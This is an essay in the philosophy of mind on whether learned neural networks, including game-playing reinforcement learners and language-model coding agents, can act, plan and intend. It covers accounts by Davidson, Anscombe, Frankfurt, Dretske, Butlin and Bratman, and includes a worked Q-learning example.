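# Whether learned neural networks can act, plan and intend

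## Learned networks and the argument from rules and representations

Artificial neural networks now run inside programs that play games, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. People say that these programs decide, plan and try, but philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true. One long-standing reason for doubt is that, according to one theory of the human mind, thinking consists in applying rules to inner symbols, and nobody puts rules or symbols into a neural network. Other philosophers and cognitive scientists reject that theory and hold that skill, the body and the surroundings explain much of what the theory attributes to rules and symbols. Rejecting the theory may or may not support the claim that neural networks act, plan or intend.

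### Networks, training and agents

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that fixes how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. A unit with incoming signals x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ computes the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and passes it through a simple function, which may, for example, keep the output at zero until the sum reaches a threshold. All the units compute much the same function, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out. (Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intelligence with such networks.) The weights start at random values, and a training procedure changes them little by little until the network performs its task well. The behaviour of a learned network therefore comes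 from weights set in training and not from rules that a programmer wrote.

Training takes three main forms. One uses labelled examples, which are inputs paired with correct outputs, such as photographs of faces with the sex of each person. The procedure compares the network's output ŷ with the correct output y and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. A common choice is the sum of the squared differences (ŷ − y)². The backpropagation algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland used labelled examples, and a simpler method of adjusting the weights than backpropagation, to train a network to give the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds, although no line of the program contained the rule "add -ed". While learning, it produced errors like "broked", which children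 also make. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network did badly on some regular verbs outside its training set, and they took this as a sign that networks match patterns and cannot learn general rules.

Next-word prediction needs no labels, because the text itself contains the right answer. A language model receives text divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. It can then write by repeatedly adding a likely token and taking the lengthened text as its new input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the model at this first stage as a completion engine, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people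 have ranked.

Training by reward suits tasks where good outcomes are easy to tell from bad ones but nobody has a stock of right answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The system is in a state s and performs an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the function π(s) → a that selects an action for each state. Because a reward may depend on moves made much earlier, the procedure has to work out which moves contributed to it. It also has to try moves of unknown value, or it will settle on the first tolerable strategy. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned Go this way, starting from only the rules and playing more than 100 million games against itself. Current language models commonly go through all three kinds of training in turn.

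A language model on its own only continues the text it is given. It becomes a language-model agent when engineers place it inside what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs any tool the output calls for (such as a web search or a program test), keeps records, and puts the results into the next input. The harness repeats this cycle without a person steering each step, so the model's outputs affect its later inputs. The textbook defines an agent as anything that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt. This definition is adequate for engineering, but it does not say what makes a piece of behaviour an action, and philosophers have competing theories about that.

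Two systems illustrate the question. One is a network trained by reward to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and success seems to require looking ahead. The other is a language-model coding agent that receives a programming job, writes a list of tasks into a file and works through it. The list is stored outside the network, in words anyone can read, and the harness feeds it back to the model during the job.

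### The classical picture of mind

For much of the late twentieth century, the dominant theory in cognitive science compared the mind, or at least its higher functions, to a digital computer. On this classical view, the mind stores information as strings of symbols and thinks by transforming those strings step by step according to a program. Which rules apply depends only on the form of the symbols, not on their subject matter. Someone who infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" applies the same rule whether the sentences are about chess or the weather.

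The best-known argument for the classical view starts from the fact that anyone with a command of English who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who gave the argument its standard form in 1988, called this regularity in human abilities systematicity. Classical theorists explain it by saying that the mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, together with rules for combining them, so whoever can build one sentence can also build the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists therefore face a dilemma, since a network either fails to reproduce systematicity or reproduces it because it implements a symbol-processing machine.

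Early artificial intelligence put the same picture into practice. Programmers wrote explicit if-then rules, and the resulting systems were easy to inspect but failed on cases nobody had foreseen. Learned networks work differently, at least on the surface. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, came to distinguish consonants from vowels through two characteristic patterns of activity across all the units between input and output, rather than through a separate unit for each category. This is called distributed representation.

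### The argument and two ways of resisting it

Put as an argument, the doubt about machine agency looks like this:

1. Acting, planning and intending require guidance by inner rules and representations.
2. Learned networks have no inner rules or representations.
3. So learned networks do not act, plan or intend.

This reconstructed argument combines a thesis from the philosophy of mind with one from the dispute over connectionism. It is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion.

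The argument depends on what counts as a representation. Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* minimally characterises a representation as a "stand in" inside the agent, an internal state or process that is about something and can start and guide the agent's dealings with the world. Representations can be belief-like, depicting how things are, or desire-like, depicting how things are to be. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which is easily confused with intention, the state of being set on doing something. Schlosser admits that aboutness needs explaining as much as representation does. Most theorists add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose that flies, and sometimes bees, set off a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees and can never be mistaken, and it would be hard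 to distinguish from a mere reflex. Theorists usually solve this problem by saying that the state is about what evolution or learning has given it the function of detecting.

On this understanding of representation, the representational half of premise (1) has wide support. According to Schlosser, the mainstream position is still that explaining human thought and action requires mental representations. Anti-representationalists disagree. Their favourite examples are of skilled coping, which is fluent activity that responds to the situation without deliberation, such as driving a familiar road or improvising jazz. Positing a separate representation for every finger movement of a pianist seems extravagant when trained dispositions and the situation could guide the hand. Modest anti-representationalists reject representations only for skilled activity and accept them for some higher kinds of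 thought, while radical ones want to explain all cognition and agency without them.

If the anti-representationalists are right and premise (1) is false, the argument fails, but its failure is no evidence that any network acts. Someone might similarly argue that bats do not fly because flying requires feathers and bats have none. This argument fails because flying does not require feathers, but the same objection would apply to an argument that stones do not fly. We know that bats fly from observing them. Anti-representationalists who deny premise (1) give human drivers and pianists as examples of acting without inner rules and representations, which leaves open whether a Sokoban network acts. They also usually propose another account of agency, and a learned network may fail its requirements as well; some of these accounts require a living body. A modest anti-representationalist rejects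 the premise for skilled action but may well keep it for planning, so the verdict could differ for acting, planning and intending.

Premise (2) can also fail independently. If it is a claim about what any network could contain, it is false, because it is possible to build a network that mimics the circuits of an ordinary computer, and such a network can do anything a symbol processor can. If it is a claim about the networks that training actually produces, facts about the training task do not settle whether it is true. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "developers trained this model to predict the next token" to "all it does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy", because it mistakes what a system was trained to do for a full description of the system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites with approval Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's view that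 whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

Researchers can investigate whether a network has representations and rules. To test whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, they first train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the subject's number off the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not use it. They then remove the information about number, leave the rest alone as far as they can, and check whether the model now chooses the wrong verb forms. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that subject-verb agreement got worse. Wu and colleagues provided evidence about rules in 2025, when they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to trace the values of variables through short programs. It relied on shallow shortcuts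 at first but ended up with a general mechanism that worked the same way whatever the variables and values were.

These results make premise (2) hard to defend as a blanket claim, but they do not refute every version of it. Wu's network learned a formal task, and models trained on ordinary text are messier. They can develop a general circuit for syllogisms, which stored knowledge about the world then overrides when a valid conclusion is unbelievable. Probes and interventions also do not show by themselves that an internal state can be mistaken, rather than merely transmitting a causal influence. Millière and Buckner concede that showing this requires a theory of what the state has the function of tracking. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes the wider debate as a stalemate between entrenched optimists and pessimists. Refuting premise (2), like refuting premise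 (1), would only remove an objection; it would not show that a model that represents grammatical number, for example, intends anything.

### Three things that one may deny

"Rules and representations" covers three things, and theorists who reject one often keep another. The first is explicit rules, which are instructions that the system contains and consults. The second is the representations that cognitive science posits below the level of the person, such as the states early vision uses to mark the edges of objects. Nobody finds these by introspection. The third is a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, a 2026 preprint, Facchin distinguishes the sub-personal states from the personal ones, and both from public representations such as utterances, paintings and stop signs.

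One can deny that networks follow explicit rules and still hold that they have representations. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended a position called "representations without rules", on which brains and good network models contain representations that explain behaviour, but the transitions between them follow soft regularities, which have exceptions, rather than the fixed steps of a program. Kenneth Aizawa answered that one can always devise strict rules that fit the behaviour of any network whose states can be described as representations. Marcello Guarini replied that rules devised in this way have little to do with the rule-following that matters to cognitive science. Schlosser also separates the two issues, arguing that planning requires representations but that this implies nothing about symbol processing.

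The step from sub-personal representations to beliefs and intentions is just as doubtful. Facchin, an anti-representationalist, would like to eliminate both, but he acknowledges that eliminating the personal states takes further argument. Some philosophers hold that talk of belief was never a theory about symbols in the head. If they are right, no discovery about brain processing would directly refute it. List does define beliefs and desires as representations, but he locates them at a high level of description. On his view, an account of a system's low-level algorithm no more rules out beliefs than an account of firing neurons rules out a voter's reasons for choosing a party.

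It is also unsafe to infer that a model has beliefs because it contains usable information, since it can contain such information without any state that clearly plays the role of a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model treated a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they were probably detecting something other than truth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related objection to Grindrod, who argues that a language model's words are about the world because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and external affairs. Even if that is correct, it leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally, so it does not justify crediting the model with mental properties.

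Nobody in this debate denies that there are public representations, such as the coding agent's task list. The list is about the job, can be wrong, and affects what happens next. But it is not a representation inside the network, and whether it could count as the agent's own plan is a separate dispute.

These distinctions matter because both premises have to concern the same item. If the item is explicit rules, premise (2) is most plausible, but premise (1) then requires more of human agents than a representationalist like Schlosser does. If it is sub-personal representations, premise (1) is the mainstream view, but premise (2) has to be reconciled with the experiments on grammatical number. If it is beliefs and intentions, premise (1) is nearly true by definition for planning and intending, since nobody intends without an intention, but premise (2) then assumes most of what the argument is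 meant to prove.

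## What makes behaviour an action

Acting demands less than planning or intending, so premise (1) of the argument is most likely to fail for acting. An action is something an agent does, not something that merely happens to her. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, contrasts raising a hand in greeting with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and an ordinary kick with the kick that follows a tap below the kneecap. Reasoning one's way to a solution likewise differs from having it come to mind while the mind wanders. A bodily movement can be the same whether or not it is an action, so philosophers have looked for the difference in what causes it, what the agent knows about it, or who controls it.

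Wong also distinguishes between whether a particular piece of behaviour is an action and whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have seldom asked the second question because they were mostly discussing healthy adults, but with machines it comes first. An engineer can tell whether an output comes from what a network has learned or from a faulty circuit, but that alone does not show that the learned output is something the network does in any substantial sense.

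### Causes, reasons and guidance

*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), which collects papers from 1963 onwards, distinguishes actions from other behaviour by their causes. Someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude", such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. Suppose a woman flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. This desire and belief cause her action and also rationalise it, meaning that they show what counted in its favour from her point of view. If flipping the switch also alerts a prowler she doesn't know about, she has still done only one thing, which is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler".

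Davidson insisted that the reason must cause the action, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. A driver nearing a turn has a reason to raise his arm, to signal, but he may be waving to a friend. Davidson argued that nobody had explained the "because" in "he raised his arm because he wanted to signal" without treating the desire as a cause.

Someone's desire and belief can give them a reason to do something, and cause them to do it, without their doing it intentionally, as Davidson himself showed. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he would be rid of them if he loosened his hold. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause him to let go, but he does not do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal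 chain. The deviance can also occur after the movement. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. One might rule out this case by requiring the result to come about roughly as the man had reasoned that it would. The climber's case is harder to rule out, because the deviance occurs between his thoughts and his movement. Requiring his desire to first produce a further desire to loosen his hold would not help, because the further desire could also cause the movement by unnerving him. Davidson went on believing that reasons are causes, but he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions, and so of defining intentional action in causal terms.

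In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe defined intentional action by whether the question "Why?", meant as a request for a reason, applies to it, rather than by its causes. Someone asked why she is pumping water can answer "to fill the tank". If she is asked why she is making the pump squeak and says she did not know she was, the question does not apply. She also knows without observation that she is pumping water, but she has to hear the squeak to know about it. Wong takes this account to imply that only human beings are genuine agents, since only they can give reasons. But *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) points out that Anscombe allowed that a cat's movements can be intentional.

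In 1978 Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories define an action by what came before it and ignore how the agent is related to the movement while it happens. He proposed that a movement is an action when the agent guides it. An agent can guide a movement without constantly intervening. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to correct it. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but if a boy tied strings to them and pulled them through the same motions, the spider would not be doing anything. The account handles the climber well, since he has lost control of his hands. It is less clear what makes guidance the agent's own. Our pupils adjust to changes in the light, but that is the work of a mechanism in us and not something we do.

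Davidson's account requires representations, since it explains actions by beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, he held that only creatures with a language have such attitudes. Anscombe's account posits no inner state that sets the body moving, but in the human case it requires a person to know what she is doing and why, which is representation at the level of the person. Judging from the spider example, Frankfurt's account seems to require neither kind of representation. If he is right, premise (1) is false of action in general, although it may be true of intentional action. *Agency* notes that defenders of the causal theory can accept this by limiting their theory to intentional agency and allowing for simpler kinds. Philosophers call the simplest kind minimal agency. They disagree about its conditions, and some enactivists, who credit bacteria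 with it, require a metabolism.

### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske kept Davidson's idea that thought governs action, but he explained thought so modestly that a bird can meet the requirement. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions. An output of type B is an action when an inner state of type R causes it, and

1. R-states are correlated with some feature E of the surroundings;
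2. the system has learned to produce B when it is in an R-state;
3. it learned this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

A bird pecks at various things, including red pellets, which put its visual system into a particular state and taste good. After a while, the bird pecks whenever it is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it used to occur when red pellets were present. Dretske concluded that the state represents red pellets, or even that the bird thinks there is one in front of it. The third condition matters because a state might represent something and cause a movement without its content making any difference. Here, the correlation that gives the state its content also explains why the state causes pecking.

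Dretske's view applies to learned networks because training creates this sort of connection, but it may count too many of them as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas. Training connected that pattern to the output "panda", and did so because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. Butlin takes this as a reason to deny that the conditions are sufficient, because AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures but pursues no goal. The heart also has a function, and nobody thinks it is an agent. Dretske once wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, arguing that intelligence has to come from learning and an artefact's abilities do not, although he had already discussed learning in connectionist networks.

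### Learning from consequences

Butlin repairs the account by specifying what the learning must respond to. During training, AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas the output of a system that learns by reward helps determine its next input. Butlin holds that an agent is a system that selects some of its outputs in response to inputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Such learning uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

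Q-learning, a common method of learning by reward, shows what this sensitivity amounts to. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. When it has acted, received a reward R and arrived in a new state s′, it computes the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where a′ is the action with the highest estimate in the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves Q(s, a) some way in the direction of the error.

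Suppose a game has two rooms. In the first room, the player can pick up a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or open the door to the second room for no points. The second room has a chest, and opening it earns 10 points and ends the game. The discount factor γ is 0.9, each update corrects half the error, and all estimates start at 0.

In round one the system happens to take the coin. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for the coin rises to 0.5. In round two it tries the door and then the chest. The error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0. The error for the chest is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. If the system went by its estimates now, it would still take the coin. In round three it explores by trying the door again. The door brings no points, but it leads to a room where the best action has an estimate of 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 −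 0 = 4.5 and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. From then on the system prefers the door. With further play the estimates approach 10 for the chest, 9 for the door and 1 for the coin.

The system has learned to open the door because of what opening it leads to. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the system would settle on the coin. Butlin does not require the system to represent which state an action leads to. A system can learn by playing many games to the end, recording how much reward followed each move, and then favouring the moves with the highest average reward. It stores nothing about where a move leads, yet Butlin counts it as an agent because the consequences of its moves still shape what it learns. So this account of minimal agency requires less inner representation than a planner would seem to need.

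Suppose someone trains another network on labelled examples taken from the finished player ("first room, door" and "second room, chest"). It plays the game equally well. Butlin nevertheless denies that it is an agent, because its training would have worked the same way if the labels had said "coin". The value of opening the door explains why the examples have those labels, but it played no part in how the network learned from them. Many readers will find this hard to accept, since the two systems behave alike and differ only in their pasts. Butlin replies that accounts based on what happens inside a system when it acts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a network trained by reward to play Atari games, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. This reply works only for someone who already agrees that the Atari player is an agent and AlexNet is not. Frankfurt's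 account might distinguish them in another way, since only the Atari player has an ongoing course of behaviour that it can correct, but then the network that copied the player would also seem to qualify as an agent.

### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

The two-room player has learned that the door is worth 9, but it has no record of why. If someone empties the chest, the system still opens the door in the next round, finds nothing, and lowers its estimate for the chest from 10 to 5. Its estimate for the door stays at 9, because it updated that estimate before it found the chest empty. In the following rounds, the estimate for the door falls to 6.75, 4.5, 2.81, 1.69 and 0.98. The system opens the door six times without reward before it goes back to the coin.

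Other systems learn a model of their environment. The simplest kind fills in two tables, one with the state that follows each action and one with the reward to expect. Before acting, it works out what each sequence of actions would bring over several steps, and starts on the best one. If such a system records only the latest reward, one visit to the empty chest is enough to change its choice. The entry for the chest becomes 0, the next search gives the door a value of 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the system takes the coin.

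Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search forward in this way are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Davidson's account helps explain why. The entry "the door leads to the chest" works much like a belief, and the reward table works much like a set of desires. Together they cause the system to open the door and provide a reason for opening it. Such a system could also have a deviant causal chain, in which the tables cause the right move in the wrong way. For example, the high value of the chest might make a number overflow, and the resulting fault might happen to produce the output "door". An engineer could distinguish this from the normal route from the tables to the output, because that route is known. No one can specify the normal route in the climber's case, and knowing it for this system does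 not provide a general definition of the right way for reasons to cause an action.

Like a belief, a table entry can be wrong and can guide behaviour, but it does not belong to the large web of attitudes that gives a person's belief about a door its content. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that beliefs require language will deny that the system has any beliefs. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently as the essential property of every agent, natural or artificial. By that standard, the player that searches ahead would be an agent, but the one that only stores values probably would not, even though it is minimally an agent for Butlin. Nobody writes the tables in a large network, so whether training has produced anything with the same function is an empirical question.

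### Five cases

A sneeze is not an action on any of these accounts. Pepper causes it, not a desire or belief. Asked why she sneezed, the sneezer can mention the pepper but has no reason to offer. She does not guide the sneeze and never learned to produce it.

Thermostats are harder to classify. A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature and turns on the heating, which corrects departures from a set point. Davidson's account excludes it if we suppose that it has no beliefs or desires. Frankfurt's account gives no clear answer, because it assumes that there is an agent to which the guidance belongs. Dretske excluded thermostats because an engineer made the connection between the state and the heating, and the thermostat did not learn it. Daniel Dennett asked why that should matter if evolution or design can set up the same connection. Butlin concedes that it is unsatisfying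 to reply only that thermostats, and plants whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would otherwise count as agents. Räz gives a better answer, which is that agency requires control, control requires that the mechanism behind the behaviour be the system's own, and a system makes a mechanism its own by learning what succeeds. But if spiders walk without having had to learn it, this requirement excludes one of Frankfurt's clearest cases, so learning looks more like one good source of control than the only possible one.

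The image classifier meets Dretske's conditions but not Butlin's. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, share the common view that such systems are not agents, because they only predict and categorise. They are willing to use the word "agent" for a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when it detects dust, as long as we remember how limited an agent it is.

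Of the five, a game player trained by reward is the strongest candidate for agency. It meets both Dretske's and Butlin's conditions, and it can correct its behaviour as the game changes. On Butlin's account, it remains an agent after training ends, because past learning still explains its outputs. Whether it acts intentionally in Davidson's sense depends on whether it has anything like beliefs and desires. It fails Anscombe's test as applied to humans, because it cannot give reasons for what it does.

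On Butlin's account, whether a language model is an agent depends partly on how it was trained. Butlin denies that a model trained only to predict the next word is an agent. Its predictions affect its later inputs when people use it to write, but not during training, so it has not learned to exploit the effect. Models trained further by reward are harder to classify. If developers reward whole answers, each answer can be treated as a single output. The model then resembles a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best, and Butlin does not generally count such systems as agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next. But each word can also be treated as an output, and then early words are rewarded partly for the later words they make possible. Training on long tasks avoids this ambiguity. If developers reward a coding agent only when the finished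 program passes its tests, opening the right file early brings no immediate reward but puts useful text into the next input. Such a system meets Butlin's condition, at least for the outputs that the reward training shaped. Many of its outputs may still result more from imitation, and Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, so the answer can be a matter of degree.

Anscombe's test helps little with language models. A coding agent can give a reason for anything it has done, but it has learned from human text what reasons sound like, and it often has the record of its earlier steps in its context when it answers. A fluent answer is therefore poor evidence that it knew without observation what it was doing.

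### Goals from designers, and what is up to a system

An agent can act on a goal it did not choose. The bird acts when it pecks at red pellets, even though it finds them tasty because of evolution and not by choice. So the objection that the programmer chose the points in the game, and therefore the goal, does not rule out action altogether. Chai and Railton do accept that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents, and that natural agents, by contrast, revise their final goals as well as the means.

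Learning adds control over the means. Räz describes a simple game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and a defender has to move to the same spot to block it. The defending program's designers write its learning rule but do not tell it what the arrows mean, which it learns from rewards for successful blocks. Räz describes this as a gradual transfer of control from the designers to the program. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, similarly distinguish dispositions like the fragility of glass, which a thing has without working for them, from abilities that an agent acquires through practice and feedback. They hold that systems which follow programmed logical rules have only dispositions of the first kind, while reward learning makes abilities possible. But they describe people who practise as intentionally attempting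 what they are trying to learn, and a system whose first moves are random does not obviously do that. Their argument gives more support to a likeness between reward learners and people than to the claim that the learners act.

A deeper worry is that nothing is "up to" a trained system. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier reserves the word "agent" for entities that things can be up to. She takes the idea from Helen Steward, who holds that an agent settles what happens, in the sense that its action did not have to occur. This is narrower than an earlier definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, under which an earthquake counted as an agent. Van Lier's example of a doubtful case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. It could be called autonomous, because it works without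 a researcher, or a higher level of automation, because people have largely fixed in advance how it proceeds. She proposes that an agent's behaviour should follow stable patterns from which it can always depart, and that the patterns should come from the agent's nature, history and environment.

A trained system may be able to meet this requirement even if it does not choose its goal. Steward's animals do not choose their basic needs either. An animal has to eat, but it settles when it eats and how it gets to the food, and for Steward settling how one does things is enough for agency. A game player that works out its own route to a given goal is therefore at least a candidate. Steward also believes that agency is incompatible with determinism, and on that view a player whose every move follows from its weights and its input settles nothing. But that argument applies to every agent in a deterministic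 world, including people, and van Lier does not rely on it. She calls a system an agent if things appear to be up to it.

Van Lier leaves open whether language models can act. She asks whether they can decline to respond, and whether they can settle anything without a prompt. She also argues that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user who writes the prompts and checks the results, which makes it at most a dependent part of a joint agent. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but it fits a coding agent less well, because a coding agent's later inputs come mostly from its own earlier commands. Programs usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. This makes the text harder to predict, but it is not a good reason to say that the text is up to the model, just as the result of a coin toss is not up to the person who tosses it. A model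 can also decline a request, and if it learned to do so from what its refusals led to, then declining is one of its actions on Butlin's account.

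## What intending and planning add to acting

Davidson, Frankfurt and Dretske were explaining what an agent does now, but people also intend to do things later. A woman who intends to fly to Lisbon in April may do nothing about it for weeks, but she is already set on going, and this affects what else she decides. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguishes doing something intentionally from intending to do it. He thinks a theory of intention should start with intentions for the future, because people seldom say they intend to do what they are already doing.

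Bratman argues that doing something intentionally requires intending something, though not necessarily that very thing. He therefore rejects what he calls the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally also intends to do it. In his example, a skilled player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but each game is hard and trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. He hits target 1 in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. According to the Simple View, he therefore intended to hit target 1, and since he was trying for target 2 in the same way, he must have intended to hit that as well. But Bratman holds that it is irrational to intend two things one knows to be incompatible, and there is nothing irrational about the player's strategy.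 Hugh McCann defended the Simple View by denying that such pairs of intentions are always irrational. If Bratman is right, showing that a machine does something intentionally would not settle what it intends, or whether it intends anything for later.

### Why an intention is more than a desire and a belief

Davidson's early account of action encouraged philosophers to reduce intentions to combinations of desires and beliefs. Bratman objects that such combinations leave out how an intention settles what to do. Someone can want two things equally, know how to get each, and still be undecided. Desires can also conflict without being irrational. Bratman can want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but he cannot rationally intend both.

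Bratman (1987) developed these ideas into the planning theory, which treats intentions as parts of plans that are incomplete at first. Once the woman has decided on Lisbon, she tends not to reconsider, although she would if the airline went bankrupt. As Schlosser points out, someone who gets up early to catch a plane does not have to remind himself of his reasons for travelling. Her intention also rules out incompatible options. If a friend invites her to a wedding in Oslo on the same weekend, she cannot add it to her plans, however much she would like to go. She also has to take the steps needed to carry out her intention. If she never books a flight, something has gone wrong, whereas a person who merely wants to see Lisbon can want that for years without doing anything about it.

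Intentions benefit creatures with little time to think. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes them as stored results of deliberation, without which nothing would connect making a plan with acting on it later. Intentions also let other people, and one's later self, rely on what one will do.

Bratman says his case against the reduction is indirect. He sketches a theory on which intentions are states of their own, and the more plausible the theory, the less reason there is to reduce them. A rival view, which Brunero calls cognitivism in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, explains the demands on intentions by the demands on beliefs. If intending to be in Lisbon involves believing that one will be there, then anyone who also intended to be in Oslo that day would have contradictory beliefs, which would explain what is wrong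 with intending both. But people sometimes intend things without believing that they will succeed, as a player may when aiming at a single difficult target. *For a science of layered mechanisms* instead treats intentions as goals that have passed a series of checks, such as whether they are possible and whether it is up to the agent to achieve them. The question of whether machines can intend depends little on this dispute, because even if an intention is a kind of goal, it does things that other goals do not, and one can ask whether any state of a machine does them.

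### A choice between two equal routes

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people stick with a goal they have settled on. Fifty students moved a hungry character across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two equally good, equally distant restaurants. They were asked to take as few steps as possible, offered a bonus for efficiency, and warned that random drift would sometimes push the character off course. The instructions did not mention intentions. In the last of ten games, the researchers rigged the drift. As soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, it pushed the character back, closer to the other restaurant than to the first. Of the 50 players, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. The researchers also ran the game 50 times with a program that chooses moves by their expected reward, and it switched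 to the nearer restaurant every time.

If people act only on desires and beliefs, those 35 players made a mistake, because after the push everything they wanted and knew favoured the other restaurant. Their choice makes sense if they had settled on a restaurant and did not reconsider. Perhaps, though, their fingers just kept going in the same direction. This is less likely to explain another experiment, in which players came to a crossroads. One path led to a single restaurant, while another of the same length kept both within reach. Players tended to avoid the second path, although nothing had yet pushed them off course. The reward-maximising program had no preference between the two paths.

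Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, later replicated the effect of the rigged drift. They also found that people stuck to their goals more firmly when somebody else was present, even though each player had a separate task. This fits the idea that intentions help people coordinate, and suggests that a machine playing alone might have less use for intentions.

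### Intending now and intending later

In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle distinguished prior intentions, which people form before they act, from intentions in action, which are part of the acting itself. A man thinking about a problem may suddenly get up and pace around the room. He paces intentionally, so he has an intention in action, but he never formed a prior intention to pace. Searle thought that philosophers who reject the Simple View had overlooked this distinction. Bratman replies that his objection does not depend on overlooking it. The video-game example concerns what the player intends while playing.

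Elisabeth Pacherie proposed three levels of intention in 2008. A distal intention concerns something later and can leave the details open, such as a guitarist's intention to play a song at a party next week. Once she is in the room with her instrument, a proximal intention adapts the plan to the situation, starts the performance and keeps track of it. Motor intentions control the individual movements and adjust them from moment to moment. Schlosser describes how practice shifts control between levels. A beginner has to intend each finger placement, but later she only has to intend to play the chord, and eventually only the tune. Motor schemata, learned sets of commands that represent a goal state without the player having to think of it, control the remaining details.

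A machine could have states at one level but not at the others. For example, a network that controls a robot hand might have something like motor intentions but be unable to intend anything for next week. The argument from rules and representations is strongest for distal intentions, because some state has to connect the decision with an action that may be months away. Schlosser argues that it is very hard to see how anything but a representation could do this.

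### Searching and being committed

"Planning" can mean searching through options or being committed to a course of action. A chess program plans in the first sense, by working out where different sequences of moves would lead and picking one. The woman who is going to Lisbon plans in the second sense. People can search without committing themselves, as when they compare routes for a trip they will never take, and they can commit themselves without much searching, as when they accept the first suggestion.

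AI researchers call a choice model-free if it relies on stored estimates of value, and model-based if the system searches ahead with a model of its environment. Model-free choice takes little computation but adapts slowly. In the game with the coin and the chest, the player kept opening the door to an empty chest because its estimates were out of date, though it may seem to have been sticking to a decision. Model-based choice adapts as soon as the model is corrected, but every extra step of looking ahead takes more computation.

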